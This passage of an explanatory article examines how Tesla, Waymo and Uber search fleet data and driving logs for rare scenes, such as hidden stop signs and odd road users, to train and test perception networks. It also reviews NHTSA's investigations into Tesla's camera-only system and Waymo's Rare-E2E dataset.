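Tesla checked the repair with what Karpathy calls unit tests, a term from software for small programs that each check one function. Each of Tesla's tests is a set of labelled images of one situation, such as stop signs behind leaves, and the team tracks the network's pass rate as it retrains. As a rough example, Karpathy said the pass rate might rise from 40% to 99%.

Like errors on bicycle racks, errors on hidden signs barely affect an overall average, so they need a test of their own.

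Karpathy didn't give the size of the test. Suppose it had 200 images and the network went from passing 80 to passing 198. The 95% confidence intervals for the pass rate would be 33% to 47% before retraining and 96.4% to 99.9% after, so luck could not explain the improvement. The result would be strong evidence that retraining helped with images like those in the test.

The score would be a much less reliable measure of performance on the road. If Tesla drew the 200 images at random from the collection in the table, about two of them would show signs that are more than 90% covered. A network could fail both, pass all the others and score 99%. On the road, where such signs make up a tenth of the hidden ones, the same network would miss 10% of hidden signs. That error rate is far outside the confidence interval, which accounts only for chance in choosing 200 images from the collection and can't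 correct for signs that never entered it.

This seems to be a real concern, since the patent describes using the uploaded images for both training and validation. Duplicates are a related problem. Many cars drive past the same overgrown sign, and if pictures of it are in both sets, the network may pass the test by recognising that junction. Even without overlap, 200 images might show only 40 signs from five angles each. If the two failures were both views of one sign, the fair result would be 39 signs out of 40, and the true failure rate could be as high as 13%. Engineers can avoid both problems by splitting the data by location and counting signs instead of images.

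A graded test would be more informative than a single pass rate because it can show how much of a sign must be hidden before recognition starts to fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, hides parts of British road signs behind opaque rectangles, reducing the visible portion from 100% to 10% in seven steps. Researchers can make such images instead of searching for them, so no classifier can bias the selection. However, rectangles imitate leaves poorly, because leaves move in the wind and let scattered patches of colour show through.

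Test designers also have to decide what to do with signs that nobody could read. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts signs into five levels of occlusion and removes those whose defining features are hidden, so that missing them doesn't lower a detector's score. This is fair when comparing detectors, but in the example above, removing the most heavily covered signs would raise the network's score from 90% to 100% without making any junction safer.

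In 2021 Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who later advised NHTSA, doubted that a network trained on a million stop signs would recognise one covered in kudzu, a fast-growing vine. A critic on Twitter, whom EV Obsession quoted with approval, replied that recognising imperfect matches is the purpose of training. By Karpathy's rough figures, Tesla's network at first failed about 60% of its hidden-sign tests, which supports Cummings. It passed nearly all of them only after the team had collected thousands of examples of hidden signs to train it on.

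A test of the fix would also need to include lookalikes, since a network trained to recognize a stop sign from a few patches of red behind leaves might mistake other red shapes for stop signs. In June 2020, four months after the talk, Burger King ran an advertisement in which a Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign. Electrek called the bug "not too surprising" and referred readers to Karpathy's talk, but there is no evidence linking the mistake to the training on hidden signs.

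Behaviour on the road is also hard to interpret because the car may be using location data. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the owner's manual, describes a beta feature that uses GPS data as well as the forward cameras and works best on roads that Teslas often drive. If the car stops smoothly at an overgrown sign on one of these roads, a passenger cannot tell whether the camera found the sign.

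## Tesla, 2021 to 2026: 221 triggers, the removal of radar and the regulators' record

In June 2021, Karpathy told a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference, that Tesla had begun shipping cars without radar three weeks earlier. Tesla's driver-assistance software had until then combined cameras with a forward radar, but in the new cars the cameras had to measure distance and speed on their own. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* quotes him as saying that vision had become about 100 times better than radar, and that radar was starting to add noise.

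Removing radar was a much harder test of the fleet search than finding bicycles or stop signs, because this time nobody had a list of what to look for. A car without radar has to handle every scene in which radar used to compensate for a camera error. Tesla planned to find these scenes with triggers while most of its cars still had radar, then train the network on the data it collected. If the search missed a kind of scene, customers would encounter it in cars with no radar to compensate for a camera error.

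### What set off an upload

By 2021, Tesla's fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes several of them. One fired when two cameras disagreed about what they detected. The cameras' views overlap, so if only one detects a van in the shared area, at least one result is wrong. Another compared the cameras with the radar. Others flagged difficult scenes rather than errors, such as entering or leaving a tunnel, where the light changes abruptly, or a car with objects on top, whose outline a network may misread.

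A disagreement between radar and camera does not show which is wrong. The old software often slowed down for bridges, according to *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk. Car radars of the time measured height poorly, so a bridge overhead could look like a stopped vehicle in the lane. The notes list this as a fault of the old system, not as one of the 221 triggers, but comparing radar with camera should catch it, because the camera shows an open road. The comparison would also fire in a cloud of snow, where the radar still tracks the car ahead after the camera has lost it.

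The camera is right at the bridge but wrong in the snow. Musk had tweeted that it is better to rely on vision when radar and vision disagree. A labelling team that always followed this advice would copy the camera's mistakes into the training set. Tesla's team did not always follow it, since it used radar data to help check the labels.

Someone at the workshop asked whether software could generate the triggers. Karpathy thought this would be very hard, because a person first has to intuit that tunnels are a challenge. Comparisons between sensors can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only where the two sensors make different mistakes. Removing radar also weakens the search, because cars built without it cannot run the radar comparison and Tesla has to rely on its older cars for that check.

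The team ran each new network in shadow mode in customers' cars and compared its output with the old software, the radar and the driver's behaviour. After seven rounds of comparing and retraining over about four months, the training set held one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, totalling 1.5 petabytes.

The six billion labels, an average of 6,000 per video, cover far fewer than six billion different objects. Tesla's cameras record 36 frames a second, so a car that stays in view for ten seconds can receive 360 labels. Those labels help the network learn how the car moves, but they provide only one example of that kind of car.

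### What Tesla published about the switch

According to Dynamically Typed, Karpathy's main claim was that the cameras alone had higher precision and recall than the cameras and radar together, meaning that a smaller share of their detections were phantoms and they missed fewer real objects. But none of the accounts of the talk gives a value for either measure, describes the test set or breaks the result down by weather or light.

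Karpathy showed a few individual comparisons. In one, a car ahead braked very hard, and the radar lost track of it and then picked it up again, which disturbed the old software's estimate of its motion. In another, the car approached a stationary vehicle at high speed. The old software picked up the vehicle at 110 metres, while the new software started slowing at 180. At 30 metres a second, a car needs to decelerate at 4.1 metres per second squared to stop within 110 metres, but only 2.5 to stop within 180. This would be a large safety gain if it were typical, but it is a single example that Karpathy chose.

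These comparisons, like the one with the bridge, show weaknesses of radar. Cameras should do worse in fog, glare and spray. Karpathy showed videos in which Tesla's detections stayed consistent through dust and snow, but the *Tesla Vision* notes attribute the dust example to the offline labelling system. That system can use frames recorded after the dust has cleared, which a car driving through the dust doesn't yet have.

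Karpathy also gave the old system's crash rate as one crash per five million miles. For the new one, *Tesla Vision* records only that cars had driven 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. That was too few miles to judge its crash rate. If the old rate refers to Autopilot miles, a system that crashed three times as often would still have a 36% chance of driving 1.7 million miles without a crash.

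### Snow clouds and parked cars

At Tesla's AI Day in August 2021, Ashok Elluswamy, who led automatic labelling and later became the company's head of AI, gave a more detailed example from the radar project. In one clip, a truck dumped snow in front of a Tesla, and an early version of the network lost track of the vehicle ahead. The team collected similar clips from the fleet and automatically labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which he said would have taken people several months. After retraining, the network kept track of the hidden vehicle. The team did the same for about 200 conditions, and Elluswamy said this was how Tesla had managed to remove the radar.

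His colleague Milan Kovac said the whole project involved 2.5 million clips and more than 10 billion labels, well above the June figures. That is about 12,500 clips for each condition, so the 10,000 clips of falling snow were a typical number. Neither of them said how often the retrained network still lost track of a vehicle, though Tesla presumably had that figure, since Kovac said it ran over a million evaluations a week on changes to its software.

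These clips are also limited as training data. The automatic labeller uses hindsight to place the hidden vehicle, so a network trained on its labels learns to predict that the vehicle is still there, which is much better than forgetting it. But if the driver ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared while hidden for two seconds, the vehicle ends up 12 metres closer than it would have been at constant speed. Radar can often measure that difference through snow, but a network that relies on cameras can only estimate it while they are blinded.

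Tesla used simulation for scenes that even a large fleet rarely encounters. Elluswamy's example was a couple running along a highway with their dog. He said Tesla had trained the networks already in cars partly on 300 million simulated images, and that it recreated Autopilot's failures in simulation to test later versions on them.

At the next AI Day, in 2022, the example was a parked car near a junction that the software mistook for one waiting to cross. According to Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, the software computes its own plan even when a person is driving, and the car can save a recording when that plan differs from what the driver does. In this case the software planned to slow down and yield, but the driver could see that the parked car was empty and drove past. Comparing the software's plan with the driver's actions doesn't require radar or a map.

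Kate Park of the Autopilot team presented the repair. According to Zheng and Tian's *Robots, self-driving technology, and supercomputing centers* (2022), she said Tesla had collected 14,000 similar videos from the fleet or from simulation. 42HOW's *2022 AI Day* (2022) gives the number as 13,900. It also reports that accuracy in judging vehicles' movement rose from under 90% to over 95% across five upgrades that year, which would mean the error rate fell by roughly half or more.

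This is the best before-and-after figure Tesla has published for a fleet search, but it has two weaknesses. Tesla enlarged the set of evaluation scenes with each upgrade, so the first and last figures may come from different tests. Overall accuracy can also be high even when the network fails on parked cars. If nine in ten vehicles stopped near junctions were waiting in traffic, a network that labelled every stopped vehicle "waiting" would be 90% accurate but would get every parked car wrong.

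### Choosing clips since 2022

Tesla's release notes for Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also steers on city streets while the driver supervises, sometimes include clip counts. In the version 11.3 notes, which CleanTechnica (2023) reproduced, Tesla said it had improved recall for close cut-ins by 20% after adding 40,000 automatically labelled fleet clips. It said it had also given extra weight in training to 180,000 challenging videos, including some of rain reflections and road debris.

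A 20% improvement could mean that the network missed a fifth fewer cut-ins, if recall rose from 50% to 60%, or four-fifths fewer, if it rose from 80% to 96%. Other notes, reproduced by Tesla Oracle, list gains of 18% in detecting rare objects and 12% in recognising school buses. The school bus training set grew by only 5%, and Tesla also credited more accurate labels, so finding more clips was probably not the main cause.

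In October 2025, Elluswamy told another computer vision conference that the fleet could provide 500 years of driving data every day, according to Merritt (2025). At that rate, it could provide as much driving data as the 2021 set of a million videos about every 55 seconds. A trigger that fired on one in every million 30-second stretches of driving would return around 500 clips a day. Tesla still uses triggers to find rare cases such as complex junctions and unpredictable behaviour, but Merritt's summary does not give their number or precision. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest problem, because a model can do well on recorded data and then fail on the road.

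Tesla's latest account is vaguer. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators that includes data from 2025, the company says it trains FSD on a large collection of scenarios, including critical ones that most drivers never encounter. It refers readers to Elluswamy's talk for more detail.

### Two federal investigations

NHTSA has investigated two problems relevant to the switch to cameras. In a preliminary evaluation, the agency gathers complaints and company data. If its concerns remain, it can begin an engineering analysis, which may lead it to seek a safety recall. Opening either one does not mean the agency has found a defect.

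| | Unexpected braking | Crashes in reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 16, 2022 | October 17, 2024 |
| Vehicles at opening | 416,000 | 2,410,002 |
| Latest vehicle count | 695,000 | 3,203,754 |
| Incidents | 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, no crashes | Nine crashes, one death |
| Status | Closed June 29, 2026, with no action by Tesla | Engineering analysis since March 18, 2026, and still open in July |

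The first investigation covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) cited 354 complaints over nine months about cars that braked at highway speed for no apparent reason. By May 4, when the agency wrote to Tesla for information, it had 758 complaints (NHTSA, 2022).

The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports that the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the move from radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

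This is awkward for Tesla, because Karpathy had presented fewer false slowdowns as a benefit of removing radar. The cars may have begun braking for shadows instead of bridges. This also suggests that seven rounds of shadow mode did not remove every common error, since comparing the new network with the radar and the driver should expose obstacles that only the network reports.

But NHTSA does not say whether perception was at fault or, if it was, what the cameras got wrong. A planner that reacts too strongly to a correctly detected car in the next lane would produce similar complaints. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Tesla's triggers missed the problem or whether the company knew of it and shipped the software anyway. A better test would compare complaints per mile for otherwise identical cars built just before and just after the change, but NHTSA's closing document contains no such comparison.

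The investigation provides more evidence about how problems are discovered after release. Tesla had received 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as NHTSA, so it probably learned of the problem first. A trigger could also easily detect a car braking while its driver presses the accelerator. Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, but NHTSA does not say whether the team used fleet clips to make them.

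Incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, including the opening of the investigation, and owners may have stopped reporting a problem they had got used to. NHTSA closed the case because the hazard appeared low, and added that closing it did not rule out a defect.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

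The second investigation concerns FSD's "degradation detection", which is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the system when it began removing radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened the case after learning of four crashes from companies' mandatory reports. Electrek reported that one of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

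On March 18, 2026, the agency closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, issuing a document for each step under the title *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Elluswamy had shown this kind of failure in the snow clip and described it as solved, though the crashes involved other conditions and later software.

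The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the crash or the report prompted the work, rather than a trigger. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

Tesla also told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents. A crash normally produces a clip that Tesla can link to the car, so crashes should be among the easiest events to find. If Tesla could not reliably identify those with FSD engaged, its fleet searches for less obvious errors may also have had gaps.

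The nine crashes show that serious failures still occur in poor visibility, but not how often. Tesla says owners have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of those miles driven in glare, fog or dust, which nobody has published. The crashes also don't show how many others the retrained network prevented.

Tesla's main answer to glare is "direct photon counting", which it described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the problem. Tesla had used a similar phrase much earlier, in the release notes for FSD Beta 10.69.3.3, reproduced by EVMagz. It said there that it had upgraded its object detector to "photon count video streams" and retrained it with special emphasis on low visibility. The version number places that release between AI Day 2022 and version 11.3 in early 2023. If the two phrases refer to the same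 technique, cars may already have been using a form of it when some of the nine crashes happened. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the updated system.

The agency has since asked for much of the missing evidence. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA requests the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the removal of radar, and Tesla's definition of "regressions", a measure the company often uses in its internal documents. In software, a regression usually means something that worked in an earlier version but fails in a new one, so Tesla probably has comparisons between versions that it has never published.

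NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Its title suggests a collection of cases in which radar detected what the cameras missed, which would be a direct check on the 2021 search.

### The European evidence page

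Tesla wrote *Article 39* to support its request for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. Its overview lists eight studies, covering mileage, emergency braking, collisions, lane changes, driver fatigue, speed and two kinds of test drive. None reports a perception error rate, such as the share of pedestrians or stop signs that the cameras miss.

In its headline results, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of non-highway road, when owners use FSD than when they drive manually with active safety features on. Because the driver supervises FSD, the comparison measures the person and the software together. If a driver prevents a collision by braking for a cyclist that the cameras missed, the perception failure doesn't appear in the results.

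Tesla warns that drivers choose when to turn FSD on, "introducing potential selection effects into the observational comparison". If they turn it off in fog, for example, FSD's miles will be easier than the manual ones. Tesla says it can't currently divide its fleet-wide data by weather, lighting or traffic density. It therefore can't use those data to compare FSD's crash rate in fog with its rate in clear weather, which is close to what NHTSA wants to know.

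The test drives avoid some of this problem. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to FSD's performance. By the same reasoning as for rare scenes, this shows with 95% confidence only that such collisions happen less often than about once every 264,000 miles when a trained person is ready to step in.

Tesla ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, each covering a single encounter such as a crosswalk or a traffic light, and broke down the results by weather and time of day. FSD passed 99.7% of the crosswalk tests and 98.9% of the 6,974 roundabout tests. It failed about 77 of the roundabout tests, and the overview does not report how many of those failures began with something the cameras missed.

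## Waymo: searching driving logs for unusual road users

Unlike Tesla, Waymo can search full recordings of its past drives for rare scenes. The company has publicized its strangest encounters since it was Google's self-driving car project. Nearly all of them show a car handling something odd, so they are better evidence of the variety of things cars meet on the road than of the software's mistakes.

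The most famous example is a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom around a street in Mountain View, California. Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, wrote that the car was "apparently perplexed", stopped and "refused to go farther". But Urmson, the project's leader, said in his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, that the cars were able to slow down and drive safely. WardsAuto later reported a speech in which John Krafcik, the project's chief executive, said the car "knew what to do", waited for the road to clear and drove on by itself.

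All three versions can be true if the car stopped for a while and then continued. But Johnson also reported that staff had to take the wheel whenever a car could not handle a situation and shut down. People in the car could then notice such a failure immediately. On Johnson's ride, one employee sat ready to steer while another watched data on the car's reactions. A team at the company wrote fixes for problems found during the drives.

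None of these accounts says how the software classified the woman. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), the cars treated any unfamiliar moving object as a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and stopped when in doubt. The software could have mistaken the woman for a cyclist without visibly affecting the drive. Waymo's *Top 5 questions about self driving cars in Austin* (2015) uses the duck to explain why the company taught its cars to detect unfamiliar things in general instead of specific ones. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015) makes the same argument with a person on a dog-powered skateboard. The software detected the person and how they were moving, and the car slowed down and gave them space.

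The project also staged odd scenes. Staff threw piles of loose paper onto the test track and bought giant stuffed birds from a Halloween shop. Korosec (2015) reported in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that children in costumes had helped to test the sensors. Staging produces examples without any search, and the engineers know in advance what the software should detect.

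Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus* lists more encounters that Urmson described at a conference, including a streaker and a pedestrian who rolled over the car's hood. These were also successes, things the car had "learned to dodge", while the collision in the headline involved an ordinary bus.

### Anguelov's clips

Drago Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, showed a longer series of clips to students at MIT in 2019. In *Taming the Long Tail of Autonomous Driving Challenges*, he said that the company was still finding new situations after 10 million miles.

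| What the car met | What Anguelov said about the outcome |
|---|---|
| A cyclist carrying a stop sign | Nothing, except that the software must know not to stop for it |
| A pile of poles falling towards the car | Nothing, except that the car may need to learn to avoid it |
| A lane closed with cones | The car found the right path |
| An emergency vehicle's siren | The car heard it and stopped, well before some other drivers |
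| A driver running a red light at high speed | The car had a green light but waited |
| Two cyclists approaching a parked car | The software predicted that they would ride around it, and the car slowed down |
| People dressed as dinosaurs, people on horses, a man carrying a large board | Nothing (he used these pictures to show how varied the world is) |

Anguelov did not report a failure in any of them. The red light and the two cyclists mainly test prediction and planning, since the objects themselves are ordinary.

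A car can avoid the poles without knowing what they are, as long as it detects something solid in its path. Anguelov told the students that Waymo's cars had overlapping cameras, lidar and radar, and that they drove safely around things the learned models were unsure about. These safeguards don't help with the stop sign, which the software may recognise correctly and with high confidence. To avoid wrongly obeying it, the software has to work out that the sign belongs to the cyclist and not to the junction.

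Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) describes a cyclist on a pavement in Phoenix who fell into the road in front of a Waymo car. The specialist at the wheel took over and stopped the car. Waymo re-ran the scene in simulation and concluded that its software would have responded safely. This result is evidence about perception only if Waymo ran its perception software on the original sensor recordings, which would test whether the software could detect a person falling off a bicycle. If the simulation started from the cyclist's known position, it tested only the car's response.

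Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Into Oncoming Lane To Avoid Unicyclists* describes bystanders' videos of a robotaxi driving on the wrong side of a city street to overtake a group of unicyclists. Waymo said the car was avoiding the riders. If so, the software had detected them, and its decision to pass was the questionable part. Because bystanders filmed the encounter, Waymo could not have selected it to present its software favorably.

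### Too many things move at scooter speed

Waymo publicly described how it finds more examples in its 2020 post on searching its driving logs. Before then, engineers used hand-written rules about measurable features such as speed and height. Waymo explains that to find people on scooters, they might have searched for objects of a certain height travelling between 0 and 20 miles per hour. The results were often too broad because many other objects fit that description.

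The rule includes people standing at a bus stop, whose speed is 0, as well as joggers and most cyclists. Suppose a batch of logs contains 100 scooter riders, and the rule finds 95 of them along with 15,000 pedestrians and 2,000 cyclists. Recall is high, at 95%, but only one result in 180 is a scooter rider.

Raising the lower limit to 8 miles per hour would remove nearly all the pedestrians. It would also remove riders waiting at a traffic light, and it would leave most of the cyclists, who travel at about the same speed as scooter riders and sit or stand at about the same height. Scooters differ from bicycles mostly in appearance, which the rule does not use.

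### How Content Search works

In February 2020, Waymo announced Content Search, a tool it had developed with Google Research using technology similar to that of Google Photos. Its main method, similarity search, compares images:

1. Waymo's software detects an object, such as a bench or a moving vehicle, and records it in the driving log.
2. A neural network converts the object into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The network gives similar objects similar lists.
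3. An engineer supplies a picture of the thing to find, and the tool converts this into an embedding too.
4. The tool ranks the logged objects by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and returns the best matches within seconds.

A common way to compare two embeddings is to scale each to length 1, multiply them number by number and add the results:

*similarity* = *q*₁*x*₁ + *q*₂*x*₂ + *q*₃*x*₃

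Identical embeddings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose an engineer submits a drawing of a scooter rider, and its embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0). With four invented objects in the log, the search would give these scores:

| Logged object | Embedding | Similarity to the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter rider in the open | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Pedestrian pulling a suitcase | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.576 + 0.224 + 0 = 0.80 |
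| Scooter rider half hidden by a parked car | (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.216 + 0.384 + 0 = 0.60 |
| Parked car | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The nearest neighbour is correctly the rider in the open. But the pedestrian ranks above the half-hidden rider, because the car in front of the rider has changed the embedding. If the engineer keeps everything above 0.7, the search returns one of the two riders and one false match. In a real log, thousands of pedestrians might rank above the hidden rider, and a reviewer working down the list would probably give up before reaching the rider.

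The engineer could instead use the half-hidden rider as a new query, which should find other half-hidden riders. But the parked car scores 0.80 against this query and the rider in the open only 0.58, so the search would also return many cars with nobody behind them. Finding a varied set of examples therefore takes several queries, and the engineer must already have an example of each variation.

This is almost the same calculation as in Tesla's trigger classifier, with the query's embedding as the weights. Tesla has to train its weights on examples, while Waymo can start with one picture. Waymo's engineers can also look at the results and try a better query straight away.

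Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, and none of them has a simple meaning such as "has wheels". Comparing a query with each of billions of embeddings would be slow, so large search services usually group the embeddings in advance and check only the most promising groups. Waymo says it uses a process similar to Google's matching service but does not describe it in detail. If Waymo also checks only some groups, its search will occasionally miss a good match in a group it skips.

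Content Search has two other methods. One uses a model that judges whether an image shows something from a fine-grained category, such as a breed of dog or a make and model of car. This suits categories whose members look different from one another. Road debris, for instance, may be a plastic bag, a piece of tyre or a lost pair of trousers, so searching with a picture of one is a poor way to find the others. The other method uses a character-recognition model to annotate the logs with the words in each scene, so an engineer can search for trucks with an "oversized" notice.

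Waymo says the tool has sped up labelling and contributed to many improvements, including better detection of scooter riders, cats and dogs, and school buses with children about to step onto the pavement. The company does not report precision or recall for any search query, or error rates from before or after retraining.

### What a query cannot find

Similarity search works on logged objects. If the software missed a scooter rider, the log contains no object to convert into an embedding, so no query will find that rider. The method is much better at finding misclassified objects. If the software recorded a person on a horse as a cyclist, the image still looks like a person on a horse, so searching with a photograph of another horse rider should find it.

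Character recognition may help find some objects that the object detector missed, because Waymo describes the character-recognition model as annotating words found in the scene. If that model reads the whole image, it could find the notice on an oversized truck even when the detector missed the truck. Running a newer detector on the old recordings could also add some of the objects that the first one missed.

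A successful search also doesn't isolate the software's errors. A search for scooter riders returns everyone who looks like the query, including riders the car handled perfectly. To find errors, engineers would have to compare the results with the software's original labels and pick out, say, the riders recorded as pedestrians. The post doesn't mention this step.

Someone also has to think of what to search for. In a 2022 interview for Gradient Dissent, *Drago Anguelov — Robustness, Safety, and Scalability at Waymo*, Anguelov said that academic work on rare objects usually concerns things with names, such as rare breeds of bird. In driving, most of the variety is within broad categories. "Vehicle" covers both ordinary saloons and a cement mixer towing a trailer, and nobody wants to name every combination. Some rare examples are even harder to describe. A common object can be in a rare state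 or seen from a rare angle, like a fridge with its door open, and a distant point can be difficult because it is near something that hides part of the scene.

An image query works without a name for the object but still requires an example of it. In his lecture, Anguelov mentions two ways to find examples without already having one, which are to look for parts of the system that are uncertain and for outputs that are inconsistent over time. Karpathy's team used similar signals for stop signs.

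Anguelov explained in the interview that searching by model uncertainty can find examples that are hard but not rare. When Waymo looked for objects on which several models disagreed, it found distant cars in parking lots, each represented by about five lidar points. The models disagreed because the points gave too little information to place the bounding box, and labelling more such cars would not help much. Waymo's researchers have since tested scores that estimate how rare an object's features are.

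Anguelov thought Waymo should ideally collect whatever causes problems later in the system, if it could evaluate the whole system well enough to identify it. Waymo's Critic is an attempt at this, although it evaluates only the driving. Waymo says "teacher" models produce the signals for training the "student" models that scan the logs, so an engineer no longer has to think of every query.

### Uber's search through human labels

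Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, announced a different kind of search engine four months before Waymo's post. *Searchable Ground Truth* (Ashmawy, Chao and Yi, 2019) describes a database built from recordings that people had already labelled. For each frame, at 10 frames a second, it stores the type and three-dimensional position of every labelled object, along with the car's location. Engineers query it in a language like SQL, the standard database language, to find scenes with cyclists, for example, or to narrow the search to left turns or a certain road layout.

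Queries like these can describe relationships, which are difficult to express with a picture. Searching with a photograph of a stop sign, or with the word "stop", would return ordinary stop signs from all over the logs. In a database of positions, an engineer could search for any stop sign that stays within a metre of a moving cyclist for three seconds. That would find Anguelov's cyclist if the annotators had labelled the sign.

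Human labels also don't depend on the car's detector. If an annotator drew a box around a pedestrian the detector missed, the pedestrian is in the database, and engineers can find the error by running the detector on that frame. Ashmawy and colleagues say their system helps engineers understand how well the perception model performs in different places.

However, the search covers only what people have labelled. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 20 million miles would take 800,000 hours to drive and produce about 29 billion frames at Uber's rate, far too many to label by hand. The categories are also fixed in advance. If the annotators' list has only "bicyclist", a query can't separate unicyclists from bicyclists. Waymo's tool could instead start from a picture of a unicyclist. Neither Ashmawy and colleagues nor Waymo report how many rare scenes a search finds or misses.

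### Waymo's public collection

Waymo later combined both approaches to build its public dataset for end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images directly into a path for the car. Xu and colleagues used Google's Gemini alongside rules applied to automatic labels. They presented the work at CVPR in 2026, and their abstract calls the dataset Rare-E2E. It has 4,021 segments, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. They give the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would come to about 22.

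They sort the segments into eleven groups and publish the criteria for each:

| Group | What the search looks for |
|---|---|
| Construction | Detours around road closures, uniformed people directing traffic, abnormal road surfaces |
| Intersections | Unprotected manoeuvres in poor visibility or heavy traffic, complex encounters at stop signs, others breaking the rules at traffic lights, rails and cable cars |
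| Pedestrians | People hidden by objects or weather as they cross, unexpected behaviour that requires emergency action, unsafe behaviour specific to the autonomous car |
| Cyclists | Riders losing control nearby, groups of cyclists |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Passing blocked vehicles, merging on freeways, vehicles in other lanes coming dangerously close |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on narrow roads, vehicles with open doors |
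| Cut-ins | Oncoming vehicles crossing the car's path, aggressive cut-ins from the next lane |
| Foreign object debris | Animals, debris that could damage the car, floods, roadside fires, badly damaged roads |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Spotlight | Scenes containing particular rare objects |
| Others | Scenes that fit none of the other groups |

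The woman with the duck would probably qualify as both an unpredictable pedestrian and an animal on the road. The cyclist with the stop sign fits none of the specific rules, so someone would have to search for such a cyclist deliberately. The "Spotlight" group is meant for scenes found this way. In their supplement, Xu and colleagues describe its scenes as manually selected through targeted database searches using Gemini. Gemini can search from a request in words, which is more flexible than a photograph or a speed limit.

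The published criteria are too vague for anyone else to apply exactly. The old scooter rule specified a range of speeds, but an outside engineer programming "cyclists losing control nearby" would have to guess how close "nearby" is and which movements count as losing control.

Many of the groups involve difficult traffic rather than scenes that are hard to perceive. Foreign object debris, which Xu and colleagues single out as challenging for perception, is one of the three largest groups, along with intersections and pedestrians.

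### How rare the scenes are

Xu and colleagues' rarity figure of 0.03% is a share of distance, not a rate of events. It amounts to about 2,070 of the 6.39 million miles in their trial. If those miles consist only of 20-second segments driven at 25 miles per hour, each about 0.14 miles long, they contain nearly 15,000 scenes, or one every 430 miles. At that rate, an American who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet about 28 of them annually. Particular kinds of scene within the groups may be far rarer.

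As a second measure, Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score scenes from several datasets for rarity on a scale of 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of scenes in their own dataset averaged about 93, and their dataset scored higher than the others throughout the range. This supports the claim that it contains more unusual scenes than earlier datasets. But they also told Gemini to consider complexity and risk, so the score partly measures how dangerous a scene looks. Gemini also saw only the front camera's view, and they had already used it to help choose some of the scenes.

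### What outsiders can inspect

Researchers can watch the video from all eight cameras to check whether the scenes are unusual. For the training and validation segments, they also get the car's actual path and can add their own labels. *HERMES* (2026), for example, introduces a driving model trained with extra annotations of the rare situations in those segments.

The dataset allows a small test of whether the retrieved scenes are useful. Human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model gets the score of a rated path if its own path stays close enough. At speeds of 11 metres a second or more, that means within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond that the score falls steeply, to a minimum of 4. On an internal Waymo test, training on the rare scenes raised a simple model's average score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more camera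 views raised it to 7.30.

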